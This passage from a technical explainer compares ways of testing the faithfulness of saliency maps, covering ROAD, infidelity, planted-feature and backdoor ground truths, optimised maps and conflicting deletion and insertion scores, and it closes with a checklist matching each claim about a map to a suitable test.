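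Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leak can be large. They trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. They separate the leak from the rest with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

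Here I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, x′ is the altered image, C is the class and M is the mask. The test should measure the first term on the right. If every hole has the same colour, the mask can be recovered from the altered image, so the last term is zero and the leak, I(M; C), counts in full. If the holes are hard to detect, the last two terms nearly cancel.

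Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Directly adjacent neighbours each get a weight of 1/6, and diagonal ones 1/12. Because some neighbours may also be missing, the program solves for all the missing pixels together.

ROAD made the rankings of saliency methods much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, and again by removing the least relevant first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the network, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With ROAD's filling, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, so ROAD skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

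ROAD still gives blurry maps better scores, as ROAR does. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own maps improved their ROAR results.

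The shape of the removed area probably explains much of this. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from a set of bird photographs and retrained the network, its accuracy was 71%. When they removed one random rectangle of the same area instead, accuracy was 28%. A network can still classify a bird when scattered pixels are missing, but not when the whole bird is gone. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so some of the advantage of these methods may come from shape too.

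### Infidelity

Deletion tests use only the order of the scores, whereas infidelity also tests their sizes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for a map Φ and a random change I, which the tester subtracts from the input x:

infidelity = average of [I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

I·Φ is the fall in the output that the map predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. The tester chooses the output f and the kinds of change. Taking class 1's lead, f1 − f2, as the output at (2, 1) gives:

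| Change | Actual fall in the lead | Contrast gradient predicts | Squared error | Centroid predicts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 falls by 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| x1 becomes 0 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| x2 becomes 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

When x1 becomes 0, the contrast gradient and the centroid have the same error, although the contrast gradient puts its whole score on x1 and the centroid gives x1 a score of zero. Halving the contrast gradient to (3, 0) would make its prediction exact, but rescaling the centroid would not reduce its error. Infidelity is therefore worth reporting twice, once for the original map and once after multiplying the map by the constant that minimizes its error.

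Yeh and colleagues also derive the map with the lowest infidelity. It is a least-squares fit that predicts the fall in output from the change in input, so it depends on which changes the tester picks. If the tester makes tiny changes to one input at a time, the best map is the gradient. If the tester removes one input at a time, multiplying the best map by the input gives the occlusion scores. If the tester removes groups of inputs drawn from a particular distribution, the same multiplication gives Shapley values.

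The main objection to using infidelity to find the best method overall is that the result depends largely on which input changes are chosen. Infidelity works well for a narrower question, such as how accurately a map predicts the effect of a 10% change in income.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also build data for which they know the decisive features, as Shah and colleagues did with stacked blocks and Yona and Greenfeld did with paired photographs. They can then score a map by the share of its total absolute value that falls on the decisive inputs. In the running example's network at (2, 1), only x1 can change the class, and the share on x1 is 100% for the contrast gradient, 75% for the class gradient and 0% for the centroid.

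The main objection is that testers can know where the information lies in the data without knowing what the network uses, as the example with u, v and w shows. They therefore have to check the network itself, as Shah and colleagues did by blacking out the uninformative block.

A backdoor gives the tester more control. The tester trains the network to give a chosen label whenever a small pattern appears, then adds and removes the pattern to confirm that the label depends on it. Yang and colleagues built their benchmark on this idea. A network that relies on one planted pattern may be easier to explain than one that combines many weak cues, so a saliency method can pass this test and still fail on ordinary images.

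### High scores by a different route

A map can also score well because someone optimised it for the test. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that search methods now get the best insertion and deletion scores. These methods try many sets of image regions to find one with high sufficiency, which is the probability of the class when only those regions are visible. Some also use necessity, which is 1 minus the probability of the class when those regions are hidden. In the running network, with zero as the replacement, x1 has a sufficiency of 0.998 and a necessity of 0.5, while x2 has a sufficiency of 0.5 and a necessity of 0.002.

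Such a search is reasonable when the aim is to find regions that change the output. Gu and colleagues applied it to wrong answers that two vision-language models gave about objects in images. A single mask corrected 94% of the cases for one model and 96% for the other.

Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, argue that a high score can hide a change in how the network reaches its output. When they optimised maps directly for insertion on ImageNet with ResNet50, the maps scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but looked like noise and had a worse deletion score (0.207 compared with 0.139). The same procedure also produced explanations for 93% to 98% of completely black images, depending on the network.

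Their explanation is that the altered images produce the same output through different hidden units. The network in our running example can do this too. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 4) both give f1 = 4, but h1 contributes three quarters of that score at (2, 1) and none at (1, 4).

Zhang and Mcmillan measured such changes by comparing the network's hidden activity on the original and altered images. At the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the mean squared difference was 3.6 for the unconstrained maps and 0.55 for a version that blocks optimisation steps pushing activity away from its original values. That version also produced explanations for at most 0.1% of black images.

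These results are good evidence that a high insertion score isn't enough. However, similar hidden activity is only a rough sign of a similar computation, and removing the evidence for a class should change the units that respond to it. The noisy maps may even describe the network's input-output function correctly. If a strange pattern on a black background raises a class's probability, that is a fact about the function, even though no real photograph contains the pattern. A claim about how the network computes its output internally needs a separate test, such as switching off the hidden units thought to be responsible.

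### When the scores disagree

Deletion and insertion can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Among the established methods that Zhang and Mcmillan tested on ResNet50, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score, 0.065, and the worst insertion score, 0.154. This is probably because its top-ranked pixels are scattered, so blanking them out disrupts the image quickly, but restoring them to an empty image doesn't rebuild an object.

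In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) analyze ten common measures of faithfulness together. Four of them, including a version of infidelity, compare the total a map assigns to a set of inputs with the effect of removing that set. The other six, including deletion and insertion, use only the map's ranking of the inputs. Guo and colleagues prove that a map is best on all ten measures if, for every collection of sets, its totals have the highest possible correlation with the effects of removal.

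A map that gives each input one score can't always rank the effects of removing inputs both individually and in groups. For example, the function x1 + 2 × max(x2, x3) outputs 3 when all three inputs are 1. Removing x1 by setting it to zero lowers the output by 1, and removing x2 the same way has no effect, so x1 needs a higher score than x2. But removing x1 and x3 together lowers the output by 1, while removing x2 and x3 together lowers it by 2, so x2 also needs a higher score than x1.

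Guo and colleagues train a network to approximate the ideal map and report the best overall results on 12 tasks. Their theorem assumes that all ten metrics remove inputs in the same way and track the same output, an assumption published tests often don't meet. Because their version of infidelity uses a correlation, it no longer detects a map whose scores are all too large.

A user whose tests disagree should first check whether they measure the same thing. A map may predict the effect of slight changes well and the effect of removing a whole object poorly, in which case the user should report both results. If the tests differ only in the replacement value and the ranking of the maps reverses, the evidence doesn't show which map is better. The same is true when the maps' scores differ only slightly. In the breast scan study with attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied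 on deletion. Grad-CAM did slightly better on insertion and Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better on the first 30% of the deletion curve, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

Results should include separate deletion and insertion curves for at least two ways of replacing pixels, with a random ranking and an edge detector for comparison. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two replacements but subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. This can hide large differences, because an insertion area of 0.5 and a deletion area of 0.1 give the same score as 0.7 and 0.3.

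For maps made with random masks, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends stating the number, size and spacing of the masks and comparing the maps with gradient-based ones. It also suggests measuring the maps' overlap with regions marked by experts, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, combine deletion and insertion with weight randomisation because each detects a different way a map can be misleading.

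### A checklist

The right test depends on what the user claims the map shows. A claim that it divides the output into shares among the input features needs its own test, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such shares need not predict how the output changes near the input.

| Claim about the map | Suitable test | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the local slope | Change one input very slightly and divide the change in output by the size of the step | Use the output that the map differentiates, and stay inside one linear region |
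| It gives the slope of a blurred network | Average the outputs over many noisy copies, shift the input slightly and repeat with the same noise | Use the noise settings that produced the map |
| It predicts finite changes | Infidelity, with the changes that matter to the user | Report the error before and after rescaling the map |
| It ranks the inputs behind a prediction | Deletion and insertion, tracking the class's probability | Try several replacements and patch sizes, and include a random ranking |
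| It explains one class over another | Deletion, tracking the difference between the two logits | Name the rival class |
| It divides the output into shares | Add up the scores and compare the total with the change in output from the baseline | Name the baseline; a correct total doesn't prove that each share is sensible |
| It finds the informative parts of a data set | Remove-and-retrain or ROAD | Compare maps that are equally blurry, and don't treat the result as a fact about one network |
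| It finds a feature that the network is known to use | A planted feature or backdoor | Confirm first that changing the feature changes the prediction |
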